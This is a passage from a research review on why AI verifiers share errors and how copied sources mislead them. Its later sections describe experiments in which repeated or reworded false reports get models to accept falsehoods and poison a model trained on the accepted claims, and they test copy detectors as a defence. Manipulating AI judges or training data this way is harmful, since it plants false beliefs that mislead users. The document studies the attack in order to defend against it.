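Sometimes the models are right and the answer key is wrong. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, tested 37 models on the roughly 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro and found seven on which at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" option. In six of the seven, the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Bradley considers such cases exceptional. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models make rough numerical estimates. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so the key was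 not the main source of shared error there.

Errors in the answer keys could still explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. If 3 questions in 100 have a wrong key, they make up 6% of the marked errors of a model that misses 50 and could make up 30% for a model that misses 10. Two excellent models would give the same correct answer to those questions and be marked wrong each time. Ding also found some GPQA questions that looked ambiguous or mislabelled, and all four models in the small comparison missed six of the 46.

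The wording of the options alone can produce agreement. Bradley gave GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension problems without their passages, 1,200 times each, and on three of them it chose the same wrong answer over 99% of the time. When he also removed the questions and asked it to pick from the list of answers, its choices were still heavily lopsided, sometimes towards the same answer as before. Such a preference is not evidence of what the model learned about the subject, and it may disappear when a verifier has to judge a written claim.

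Uncertainty about the world also makes errors correlate. Forecasters who all give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors, though none of them has made a mistake. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. By the formula for the effective number of sources, three models with that correlation count as about 1.2 independent sources. The lower human figures suggest that unpredictable events don't explain all of the correlation between models, provided that the human forecasters' questions were about equally hard to predict.

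Models may also have learned to judge evidence in the same ways. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same evidence on 300 claims from professional fact-checkers and did not let them search for more. They scored how often two models made errors on the same claims, where 0 is the overlap expected from the models' accuracy alone and 1 is complete overlap. The highest score for two different models was 0.78, between a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 31 billion, which come from different developers.

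Both were much too cautious. They reached a definite verdict on only 146 and 159 of the 300 claims, and each recognized just 44 of the 105 claims that the evidence supported. A smaller Qwen model reached verdicts more often and recognized 72. Much of the overlap therefore probably comes from a shared tendency to withhold verdicts rather than shared false beliefs. Better search results would help such models only if the results also made the models more likely to reach a verdict. When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced Qwen with Gemma as the auditor in a multi-step procedure, the resulting errors overlapped no less with those of the original Qwen judge.

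None of these comparisons traces a shared wrong answer to a document. Doing that requires searching the training text, as Ravichander and colleagues did to find false package names.

### Misconceptions that people wrote down

The source of the error is clearer with popular misconceptions, because people believed and published them before any model repeated them. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans created the standard test, TruthfulQA, in 2021. It has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, and most are built around a false belief common enough to appear often in training data. *HalluLens* (2025) summarizes the original results as showing that larger models tended to be less truthful.

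That fits source errors better than recall errors, since a larger model usually retains its training text better, including the myths in it. But the result comes from 2021 models, and Kalai and colleagues note that later training can remove some common misconceptions. A model can also stay truthful on the test by declining to say anything useful, so the test scores informativeness separately.

OpenAI's WebGPT, also from 2021, is a version of GPT-3 trained to answer questions with references using a text-based web browser. It did better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3 without the browser, so live web pages may have corrected some misconceptions that the model had absorbed. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search, though, because OpenAI also trained WebGPT on human demonstrations and on human preferences between answers. WebGPT still did worse than people, and OpenAI attributed part of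 the gap to quotations from unreliable sources.

No known test from 2025 or 2026 measures whether live search corrects popular misconceptions in current models or returns pages that repeat them. The closest results concern other kinds of questions. *Look It Up* (2025) compared four models from OpenAI and Anthropic with and without their built-in web search on questions whose answers don't change over time. Search corrected more answers than it made wrong, but a substantial share of answers stayed wrong. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search generally improved accuracy on answerable questions but made models worse at declining unanswerable ones. Models declined more reliably when the search results included negative evidence.

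If that carries over to misconceptions, much depends on whether somebody has published a correction and whether the search engine ranks it high enough. Famous myths have many debunking pages, but there may be none for the story of the composer who supposedly died poor, only probate records that nobody has put online. An average over famous myths would therefore overstate how well search works on obscure ones.

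TruthfulQA would be a poor test of this circularity today. Its questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so a model may have trained on them and a search may return them. A useful test would need to use less familiar misconceptions and record which retrieved pages repeated the myth, which corrected it, and what the model answered without the pages.

### Shared errors with and without retrieval

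All the studies of shared wrong answers described above tested models without search. Search could make verifiers' errors less alike if the pages supply facts the models would otherwise get wrong, or more alike if every model reads the same misleading page. No known study runs the same models with and without live web search and compares how often they share a wrong answer.

The closest study is *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, by Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026). They gave 34 models 169 multiple-choice radiology questions, once without help and once with a report that a separate system had compiled from a curated medical reference. Every model received the same report. With the report, average accuracy rose from 74% to 81%, and the median share of models choosing the most popular answer rose from 85% to 97%.

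Most of the extra agreement was on right answers. The models agreed more on 95 questions where the majority was right and on 11 where it was wrong. The number of questions with a correct majority fell from 153 to 149, even though the average model had improved. The number of questions on which at least 80% of the models chose the same answer but fewer than 40% were right rose from one to three. These counts are small, and some of the study's summary figures conflict. For example, one pooled average of disagreement is higher than the averages of both groups it combines. Still, the counts show how shared evidence can improve individual models while making their majority vote slightly less accurate.

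Overall agreement between models can't show whether they share errors, because it rises whenever they become more accurate. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* (2026) also found much more agreement between models when they had retrieved text, but accuracy rose too, so some of that agreement is on correct labels. The rate at which two models give the same answer when both are wrong would distinguish shared errors from shared correct answers, but neither study relies on that measure.

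Retrieval can also make stable errors inconsistent. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) varied the wording of questions drawn from Wikipedia and let a model retrieve Wikipedia text. Many questions that had produced errors under every wording now produced answers that changed with the wording, while a smaller number shifted in the opposite direction. The likely reason is that different wordings retrieved different documents.

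Verifiers on the open web write their own queries, so two of them may read different pages about the same claim and make different mistakes. The radiology experiment removed that source of variation by giving the models identical reports. Different queries may also return the same popular page, which puts the verifiers in much the same position as the 34 radiology models, except that the page is not backed by a curated reference.

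## Experiments that retrieve from a model's own training data

In the earlier example of 1,000 yes/no questions, a model that re-read the document it had learned from went from 74% right to 90%. That model had a single source, whereas real models learn from billions of pages that often repeat the same facts, so the benefit of re-reading could be quite different. Measuring it requires knowing exactly what a model trained on, which most developers don't publish, so two research groups trained their own models and then let them search the training text.

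### Re-reading compared with new reading

In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). The training text was up to 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages. The researchers then built two kinds of index from DCLM, one from documents the model had trained on and one from documents they had held out. For each test question, they used the same search method to pick five passages from an index and placed them before the question.

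The access benefit is the improvement from retrieving the model's own training documents, since this only gives the model renewed access to text it has already processed. The novelty premium is any further improvement from retrieving held-out documents. Suppose a model's error score is 10 without retrieval, 8 with its own training documents and 7.5 with held-out ones. The access benefit is 2 and the novelty premium is 0.5, so renewed access accounts for 80% of the total 2.5-point gain.

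For the models with 728 million to 3 billion parameters, re-reading provided 72–92% of the median held-out gain. The novelty premium was largest for models trained on few tokens per parameter, and it generally approached zero as that ratio rose.

A well-trained model may still gain from new evidence. The held-out documents were new to the model, but the facts in them often weren't, since both indexes came from the same collection and popular facts appear on many pages. The more of the web a model has trained on, the less likely another random page is to add anything. A planning application that nobody had put online before would contain facts new to the model, which few of these held-out pages did.

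The error score in this experiment is perplexity, which measures how surprising the model finds the correct answer:

perplexity = P(correct answer | question and passages)^(−1/n)

Here n is the number of characters in the answer. A perplexity of 2 means that the model gives each character a probability of one half on average, and a perplexity of 1 means certainty. Perplexity can fall without the model's answer changing. On Natural Questions and SimpleQA, two sets of open-ended questions, the share of answers that exactly matched the key was nearly constant. Retrieval lowered perplexity more for smaller models on most tests, but raised multiple-choice accuracy more for larger ones.

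Part of the gain probably comes from passages that merely steer the model towards the right subject, which is another reason not to equate the access benefit with corrected errors. A median of 91% of the largest gain was already present when the index held only one token per model parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, an index of that size has 1% as much text as the longest training run used. A random index that small would miss most obscure facts. Singh and colleagues read some of the retrieved passages and found that many were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer. Some did help directly. One model first said that people were last on the moon "200 years ago", then changed its answer to 1972 after retrieving a timeline of the Apollo missions.

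### Re-reading and right answers

Accuracy better indicates whether re-reading repairs recall errors, and Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) measured it on larger models in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*. They trained five models, with 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters, on web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers and mathematical text, and used the same collection as the search index. Retrieval improved results on all three tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), Math-500 (mathematics problems) and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

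To express the gain on MMLU in terms of training cost, they fitted a curve to the accuracy of the models without retrieval. In rounded form it is

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.69 / (1 + (C₀/C)^0.35)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and C₀ is 2.48 × 10²². The curve starts at 25%, the score for guessing among four options, and levels off at 94% because some MMLU questions are faulty. The smallest model used 5.64 × 10²¹ operations and scored 60.6% with retrieval. On the curve, a model without retrieval needs 2.98 × 10²² operations to reach that score, so retrieval was worth multiplying the training computation by 5.28.

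| Parameters | MMLU without retrieval | MMLU with retrieval | Net reduction in errors | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 48.7% | 60.6% | 23% | 5.28 |
| 12.6 billion | 60.2% | 69.4% | 23% | 7.17 |
| 23.3 billion | 66.2% | 74.1% | 23% | 4.74 |
| 36.8 billion | 71.1% | 77.8% | 23% | 4.23 |
| 77.8 billion | 76.3% | 81.9% | 23% | 2.88 |

Fang and colleagues emphasize that the multiplier falls with scale, to 2.88 for the largest model. This figure is less certain than the others because it relies on a point on the curve well beyond any model they trained. In the table, however, retrieval removed about 23% of the errors at every size. The multiplier falls because, on the fitted curve, larger models need less extra computation to achieve the same proportional cut in errors. There is no sign in these results that re-reading stops helping as models grow, though five models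 from one research group are too few to establish a law.

The largest model had also trained on most of the text it searched, with 88% of the DCLM text covered and at least one full pass through every source except the two big web collections. Its gain of 5.5 points must therefore come largely from re-reading. Fang and colleagues isolated this effect more directly for the smallest model by building an index from exactly the text it had trained on. The model scored 58.6% with that index and 60.6% with the full collection, which held about eight times as much text. Re-reading therefore accounts for about 83% of the gain, inside the range that Singh and colleagues found for perplexity. The two comparisons aren't identical, since the full collection also includes the text the model had already trained on.

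The gains could have come from copies of the test questions and their answers in the training text. Fang and colleagues found 14.1% of the MMLU questions and 32.0% of the Math-500 problems in the collection, so they removed every document that shared a run of 16 tokens with an MMLU question or 26 tokens with a Math-500 problem. The MMLU gain hardly changed. The Math-500 gain shrank more but remained substantial. They left SimpleQA out of this check because a search on a SimpleQA question is supposed to find pages that state the answer.

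SimpleQA is the clearest case of retrieval making up for failed recall. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.5% of the questions correctly on its own and 74.0% with retrieval. Fang and colleagues think the model's undisclosed training data overlaps substantially with their retrieval collection, and more than 70% of SimpleQA answers are in Wikipedia. Accuracy was still 55.4% when the index held only a November 2023 copy of Wikipedia, made months before Meta released the model. The model had very probably trained on most of those articles but couldn't reproduce the facts in them.

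### What the answer keys leave out

Both experiments give good reason to think that a page can help a verifier even if the verifier's model trained on it. They show much less about errors in the sources, because test writers choose questions with settled answers, and the web is mostly right about those. A wrong page raises the perplexity of the right answer, but a few such pages barely change an average over thousands of questions. Neither group separated out the questions on which the training text was wrong. As with Calderon and colleagues' Wikipedia test, if the answer key came from a mistaken page, repeating the mistake would be scored as correct.

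A direct test would train a model on documents with known errors, let it retrieve the same documents, and count how often it kept its wrong answers. Rereading should make errors from the documents more persistent, because it corrects the model's memory even when misremembering an error had happened to produce a right answer.

The size of the models is another limitation. Fang and colleagues' largest model trained on about 1.6 trillion tokens, and Singh and colleagues' largest had only 3 billion parameters. Current models train on far more text and remember more of it. But Calderon and colleagues found recall failures in GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so newer models also make errors of this kind that a search could correct.

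### Search queries that already contain the evidence

Training data can influence a verification before the verifier reads any page, because a model often writes the search query. In a technique called query expansion, the model writes a passage like one that might settle the claim. The search system then looks for documents that resemble both the claim and the passage. The passage may contain mistakes, but it should share more vocabulary with a relevant document than the claim alone does.

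Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, asked whether models invent these passages or reproduce evidence they learned in training. They used three fact-verification benchmarks, in which claims are checked against Wikipedia (FEVER), abstracts of scientific papers (SciFact) or web documents (AVeriTeC). Each benchmark includes gold evidence, the text that its annotators judged to settle the claim. Seven models from around 2024 wrote the passages, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the gold evidence entailed any sentence in them, meaning that the sentence must be true if the evidence is. Between 27.6% and 83.5% of the passages contained such a sentence, depending on the model, the benchmark and the method of expansion.

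On FEVER, an ordinary keyword search returned 31% of the gold evidence in its top five results. Adding passages written by GPT-4o-mini to the query raised this to 36.4%. The figure was 40.5% for claims whose passage contained a sentence entailed by the gold evidence and 23.8% for the rest. The pattern was similar across the models and benchmarks, with a few exceptions. Yoon and colleagues conclude that expanding the query helped, on average, only when the passage contained some of the evidence.

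Memorization can inflate benchmark scores because a system can easily find a document when it already has a near-copy of the document's key sentence. For example, a model that has memorized an actor's Wikipedia article can write a passage that retrieves the article. It has no such advantage with a claim about last week's council vote, and fact-checkers often need help with such claims. A high score on an old benchmark therefore overstates how well the system will find evidence that is new to its model.

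Two features of the analysis probably exaggerate the effect. Yoon and colleagues compare results on the claims without an entailed sentence to the keyword search's results on all claims. Obscure claims are likely to be hard for the keyword search too, so the 23.8% figure doesn't show that expansion made those searches worse. Their filter also removed only sentences that were nearly identical to the claim. A loose paraphrase of a true claim would therefore count as entailed even if the model had recalled nothing. The researchers don't claim to have shown that particular training documents caused the passages.

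One of their examples shows a more serious problem than an inflated score. The claim was that deaths in the United States "this year", meaning 2020, were not materially different from the previous five years, but the gold evidence showed that they were far higher. The model's passage reported that mortality had held steady. A search that uses this passage will favour pages that resemble the model's mistake, even if the index also contains the correct figures.

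### How much live search overlaps with training text

How much this matters for a deployed verifier depends on how many of the pages it retrieves were also in its model's training data. No known study measures what share of live search results also appear in a known training corpus, and the available evidence is indirect.

Much of the web text used in training comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) lists C4, FineWeb and DCLM among the training collections derived from it. According to the Mozilla Foundation, Common Crawl's founders set out to imitate the way Google crawled the web for its search engine, which makes some overlap with search results likely. But a search engine selects and ranks pages, so its results aren't a random sample of the crawl. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) found that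 mostly AI-written sites made up about 10% of the sites in Bing results but 4.3% of a Common Crawl sample from 2020 to 2025. Part of that gap reflects the older pages in the Common Crawl sample.

Fang and colleagues came closest to measuring overlap when they looked up the source links that SimpleQA supplies with its answers. They found only a small fraction of the links outside Wikipedia in Common Crawl. When they added the linked pages to an index of Wikipedia, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy reached 85.2%, compared with 73.7% when they added the rest of their training collection instead. A live search for obscure facts may therefore often reach pages that open training collections lack. This is weak evidence about search results in general, because people chose the links while writing questions. Companies that run their own crawlers may also have trained on those pages.

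Matching web addresses would be an unreliable way to measure overlap. Fang and colleagues compared two text versions of Wikipedia, both from June 2025. Llama-3.1-8B scored 59.1% with a widely used version and 69.0% with one that kept more of the tables and information boxes. A training collection can therefore include a page but leave out the fact on it that a verifier needs. Some pages outside the collection also copy pages in it, so their text is in the collection even though their addresses are not. A useful measurement would have to compare the text of the pages and, ideally, the individual claims.

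Some research on search agents uses test collections that also serve as training data for language models. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) replaces commercial search with two fixed indexes, one of them a part of FineWeb, so that other researchers can repeat its tests. *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) uses Wikipedia and a sample of FineWeb. A model trained on those collections searches its own training text, so its score may not predict how well it does on pages it has never seen.

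*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) uses the live web and tries to make sure agents don't answer from memory. Its evaluators collect the address of every page an agent visits and check whether the agent could have taken its information from those pages. This catches an agent that skips the search, but it can't distinguish a page new to the model from one it had already trained on.

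## Experiments with copied and independent sources

A page that is new to a verifier's model may still be a copy of another page in the search results. Experiments from 2026 tested whether language models count such copies as independent sources, which is the mistake in the three-page example. Many models do, to a degree that depends on the model, the wording of the copies and the information in the prompt about their origin.

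Copying is common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that 18.9% of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy from another outlet. Their sample held about 28% of the archive, so it lacked many articles' copies and the true share is higher. They classified 150 of the matching pairs with the help of an AI assistant. In 123 pairs the articles shared an origin, most often a news-agency story (52 pairs) or content that one owner ran in several outlets (40). The other 27 matched only because of stock text such as paywall notices.

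### Repetition against a more credible source

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether repetition can outweigh a source's credibility. They gave 13 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, pairs of tables about fictional people, places and products. The two tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between them. They used 7,440 pairs, each in both orders, and measured how much a source label above a table changed the probability of that table's answer. Most models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social-media accounts.

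The researchers then compared one government table with tables from social-media accounts in three ways. When two accounts each had a table with the same answer, the average preference moved 33.9 percentage points towards the accounts, and all 13 models now favoured them. When a single account's table appeared twice, the shift was 30.0 points, and every model again favoured the repeated answer. But when one table carried the names of both accounts, the shift was only 6.2 points, and the models still favoured the government's answer. The models therefore responded much more to seeing the text again than to learning that a second account agreed.

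Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect, but in most cases didn't restore the original ranking. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so models that reason first may behave differently.

### One claim in one, three or ten reports

Metales and colleagues removed the opposing source and varied the number of reports. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so no model could know the answer, and attributed the reports to invented outlets. Four models judged the claims true or false. Without a report, they accepted at most 1% of the claims.

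| Share of false claims accepted | 1 report | 3 identical copies | 10 identical copies | 3 different wordings | 3 copies and a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

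None of the judges simply counted reports. Llama 3.2 and phi4 were far more likely to accept a claim with three copies than with one, but less likely with ten than with three. Gemini Flash needed only one report to accept a claim. For the two Gemini models, the increases from one copy to three were not statistically significant.

The judges accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, since the reports were almost the only evidence they had. Knowing the subject protected them somewhat. When claims were false versions of facts that the models probably knew, three copies raised phi4's acceptance rate only from 7% to 24%.

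The number of outlets also mattered. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. This seems to conflict with the finding that repeating a single account's table swayed all 13 models, including a Llama 3.2 of the same size. The results probably differ because the studies measured different things. Schuster and colleagues recorded changes in probability between two competing answers, whereas Metales and colleagues counted verdicts, which change only when a model's leaning crosses the line between false and true.

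### Reports whose correct weight is known

These experiments show that repetition changes verdicts, but not how much weight partly dependent reports should get. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) uses cases where that weight can be calculated exactly from probability theory. Each case has a yes/no fact and two independent sources that each produce three reports. The set-up resembles two weather stations, each with three clerks who write down the station's reading and sometimes make mistakes.

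Each report is right 65% of the time. The researchers varied the dependence δ, the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source, using the values 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. At δ = 1 the clerks make no slips, so the three reports are copies and share all of the station's errors. At δ = 0 the station is always right and each clerk errs separately, so the reports are independent even though they carry the same source label.

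At δ = 0.3, the source is right 74.9% of the time and each report reverses it 19.9% of the time. Suppose that the fact starts at even odds and that all three reports from one source say yes. Either the source said yes and no clerk slipped, or it said no and all three did:

P(three yes | true) = 0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ = 0.387

P(three yes | false) = 0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³ = 0.135

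Together, the three reports have a likelihood ratio of about 2.87. A single report has a ratio of 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, and three independent reports would have a ratio of 1.86³, or 6.4. Independent evidence adds on the log-odds scale, and on that scale the three reports are equivalent to 1.702 independent ones. The equivalent number is 3 at δ = 0, 1.274 at δ = 0.6 and 1 at δ = 1.

If all six reports from both sources say yes, four ways of counting them give quite different answers:

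| Method at δ = 0.3 | Weight of each source | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report | 3 | 41:1 | 97.6% |
| Discount by the effective-number formula | 1.875 | 10.2:1 | 91.1% |
| Exact calculation | 1.702 | 8.2:1 | 89.2% |
| Keep one report per source | 1 | 3.4:1 | 77.5% |

Counting every report overstates the evidence, while keeping only one per source discards too much of it. The formula for the effective number of sources comes close to the right amount here, but using it requires knowing how strongly the reports depend on one another. Removing literal copies would not help, because each report is a separate reading of its source.

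Over all possible patterns of reports, the best simple method is a majority vote within each source, followed by one vote per source. Shao and colleagues scored each method by the average squared distance between its probability and the exact one:

| Dependence δ | Count every report | Keep the earliest per source | Majority vote per source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0447 | 0.0188 |
| 0.3 | 0.0092 | 0.0235 | 0.0052 |
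| 0.6 | 0.0209 | 0.0117 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 0.0296 | 0 | 0 |

An error of 0.0447 corresponds to a typical distance of about 21 percentage points. Keeping the earliest report does worse than a majority vote because, when a source's reports split two to one, the earliest is in the minority a third of the time. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about full counting in a simulation with numerical estimates, where a method that assumed independence rapidly got worse as reports from one root source multiplied. The simulation has its dependence built in, so it provides no evidence about how real models behave.

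### Telling a model about shared sources

Shao and colleagues gave 2,976 of these cases to four commercial models, with all the probabilities and the origin of every report in the prompt. Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the exact answer in all but two cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all but one. Strong current models can therefore weigh dependent reports correctly when the prompt states how the reports depend on each other.

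The other models could not do it reliably even with that information. At δ = 1, where three agreeing reports should count as one, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them a weight of 2.9, almost as if they were independent. Two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, gave them weights of 3.4 and 5.5, though their prompt was slightly different and did not allow reasoning. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight and often just repeated the starting probability.

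The researchers then told the models to use only each source's earliest report, count it once and ignore the rest. Opus and Sol obeyed in every case, so their answers had the same error as the rule itself. At δ = 0, their average squared error rose from almost nothing to 0.044. Haiku's error rose by 0.030 at δ = 0 and fell by 0.030 at δ = 1. An instruction that corrects a model that overcounts can therefore make an already accurate model less accurate.

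A milder note stated that copies add nothing and that different reports from one source may still add something. It did almost no harm to any of the four commercial models, but at δ = 1 it reduced Haiku's error by only 0.003.

A warning based on less exact information can also make a model rely less on documents that really are distinct. According to Shao and colleagues, *Copies or Sources?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that statements about sources can reduce this reliance by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, which lowers the final odds by 4% to 11%. This effect is small compared with the swings that copies cause in weaker judges.

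Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted much more. In the news experiment, it accepted 64% of claims when given one report, but none when given three copies with a note that they came from one wire story. Acceptance should have returned to about 64%. It also rejected true claims that carried the note. When Metales and colleagues gave it three differently worded reports and called them rewrites of one story, acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. Gemini Pro apparently treated the note as a general reason for doubt, which protects against false claims but can lead it to reject a true claim when the note is mistaken. A false note that the copies were independent did not significantly raise acceptance in any model.

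### Verbatim copies and paraphrases

Repeated evidence looks less dangerous in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026), which reports more than ten million trials on twelve models in which an outside message proposed an answer to a problem. A series of messages moved the models less than the sum of their separate effects, so later messages counted for less.

This is compatible with the news experiment. A copy should carry no extra weight, so a model that gives it half the weight of an independent report discounts it, but not enough. The tasks also differ, because the twelve models could work on the problems themselves, whereas an invented person's birthplace can't be worked out by reasoning.

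Wording probably explains part of the difference too. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of false claims when they were backed by three identical copies, but 100% when the three copies were reworded. Phi4 and Gemini Pro accepted fewer claims when identical text appeared under the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News than when it appeared under the names of invented outlets. Some models seem to treat identical text from rival outlets as a sign of copying, and paraphrasing removes that sign. Llama 3.2 showed the opposite pattern, accepting 71% of claims with identical copies and 34% with reworded ones.

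Wording hardly affects a strong model's answer when the model is told where each text came from. In a separate test, Shao and colleagues replaced one report with either an exact copy or a paraphrase of another and stated its origin. Opus and Sol gave virtually the same answer in both cases. Without the origin, a model can't distinguish a paraphrase from an independent report.

### Errors that match the model's own

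Even a single page can carry too much weight if it repeats a mistake the model was already inclined to make. Kawada and Kellis describe the effect with a formula that relates the odds between two answers before and after a message:

odds after = (odds before)^w × T

Here T is how far the message pushes the model toward the answer it proposes, and w is the weight the model keeps on its original leaning. For a reader who follows Bayes' rule, w is 1. In the arithmetic tests, w lay between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave their original leanings some weight, but too little.

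Their example is 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model on its own gives 127 a probability of 60%, 137 a probability of 20% and 138 a probability of 1%. Take w = 0.4 and T = 3. If a faulty calculator reports 137, the odds of 137 against 127 become

(0.20 / 0.60)^0.4 × 3 = 1.9

and the model adopts the error. If the calculator reports 138 instead, the odds of 138 against 127 become

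(0.01 / 0.60)^0.4 × 3 = 0.58

and the model keeps the right answer. Both reports are wrong and both give the same push, but only one of them lands on an answer the model already half believed.

In experiments by Kawada and Kellis, errors of the kind the model itself makes lowered accuracy more steeply than random errors at the same rate. This means that if two calculators are each wrong on one question in ten, but one makes the mistakes the model was likely to make and the other makes mistakes it never would, the model will adopt more of the first calculator's errors.

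A Bayesian reader would correct for this through T. If a calculator is right 90% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over 100 wrong answers, a report of 137 favours 137 over 127 by 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.01), or 900 to 1. If half of its mistakes on this question are 137, the ratio is 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.5), or 18 to 1. The reader therefore needs to know which mistakes the source tends to make as well as its overall error rate.

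For a verifier, a popular misconception on a web page is comparable to 137 in the experiments. The model has probably seen it in training and gives it some probability, so a page that repeats it can persuade the model more easily than a page with an unfamiliar error. The experiments covered arithmetic, logic and scientific problems, so applying their results to facts found on the web is an inference. This inference fits well with Kim and colleagues' finding that models often choose the same wrong answers.

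### From a judge's verdict to a model's training

A judge's mistake lasts longer when another model trains on what the judge accepts. Metales and colleagues simulated a month of news for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each run contained 500 true claims and 171 false ones, and the model trained on the claims the acceptance rule let through. In the main attack, each false claim arrived as one original report and ten verbatim copies.

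A rule that simply required three reports accepted every copied falsehood but only a quarter of the true claims, because most true stories appeared only once or twice. A better rule required two reports that a copy detector had not linked to each other. It still accepted 57% of the falsehoods, because a single missed copy counted as a second source. The detector caught each copy with a probability of 92%, so the chance that it missed at least one of ten was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%.

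When phi4 judged claims using every report, it accepted 57% of the falsehoods. When it saw only one report from each group of linked copies, it accepted 33%, while its acceptance of true claims barely changed, from 51% to 50%. The trained model then absorbed 51% of the falsehoods about invented people, down from 83%. All four judges accepted fewer copied falsehoods with this defence. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved least because it usually accepted a claim on the basis of one report.

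The damage came mainly from accepting a falsehood at all, rather than from training on it repeatedly. A model that trained on every copy absorbed 86% of the falsehoods about invented people, and one that trained on each claim once absorbed 83%. A poor judge could be worse than none, since 41% of the claims Llama 3.2 accepted when it was given all the reports were false, compared with 25% if the system had accepted everything.

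Groups of agents can pass on errors without any training. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read the same feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, both under a majority vote and under review by a judge that could see the original material. Once agents exchange summaries, it is hard to see that their agreement comes from a common source. The proposed remedy is to record which fragments support each conclusion and which connections an agent added itself.

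### Why rewrites escape a similarity check

Using only one report from each group of copies works as a defence only if the system can find the copies. The first detector that Metales and colleagues used breaks each article into overlapping runs of five words and links two articles if the runs they share make up at least 60% of their combined set of runs. It caught 92% of reprints from which the researchers had cut the agency credit, the first line and about the last third of the text. When phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each reworded 200 articles but kept every fact, the detector linked none of the 600 rewrites to their originals.

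Comparing meanings has the opposite weakness, because it can mistake independent reports for copies. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Rewrites of a report get similar lists, but so do independent reports of the same fire. The typical similarity to the original, where 1 is the maximum, was 0.89 to 0.98 for rewrites and 0.84 to 0.94 for independent reports, depending on the embedding model. A threshold low enough to catch most rewrites would discard many real confirmations.

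The researchers' alternative looks for new details. A second reporter usually brings another witness, figure or place, while a rewrite keeps the names and numbers of the original. They extract these items, together with quotations, from both articles and calculate

novelty = items only in the later article / all items in the later article

Novelty is the share of a later article's items that are new, so an article with two new items out of ten has a novelty of 0.2. The test treats articles with novelty below 0.4 as copies. It correctly flagged 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs that two of the researchers had labelled as independent. Its advantage over older methods is modest, because TF-IDF, a standard way to compare texts that gives rare words more weight, separated the rewrites from these 100 pairs about equally well.

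The researchers also ran both detectors on real articles into which they had inserted the claims. With one report per group, phi4 accepted 14% of the falsehoods spread by rewrites, down from 67%. It accepted 34% when the rewriting model had also invented a few names and figures. For verbatim copies the rate was 9%, but the same text detector had selected those copies. The judge read only the outlet's name and the sentence with the claim, so these figures don't predict how a verifier would do with whole pages.

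The test did much worse on ordinary journalism. Of 63 pairs of articles based on the same agency story, release or interview, it recognized only 17% as sharing a source, because journalists who rewrite a release usually add details of their own. Articles based on the press release that misstated 120 jobs as 1,200 would therefore probably pass as separate sources. The test also made almost no difference when two outlets agreed to publish the same falsehood without copying each other. Phi4 accepted 61% of these falsehoods with the test and 62% without it.

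### What each remedy needs to know

Comparing texts requires only the full pages and, for the novelty test, the order in which they appeared. It would remove reprints and many machine-made rewrites, but not most human rewrites.

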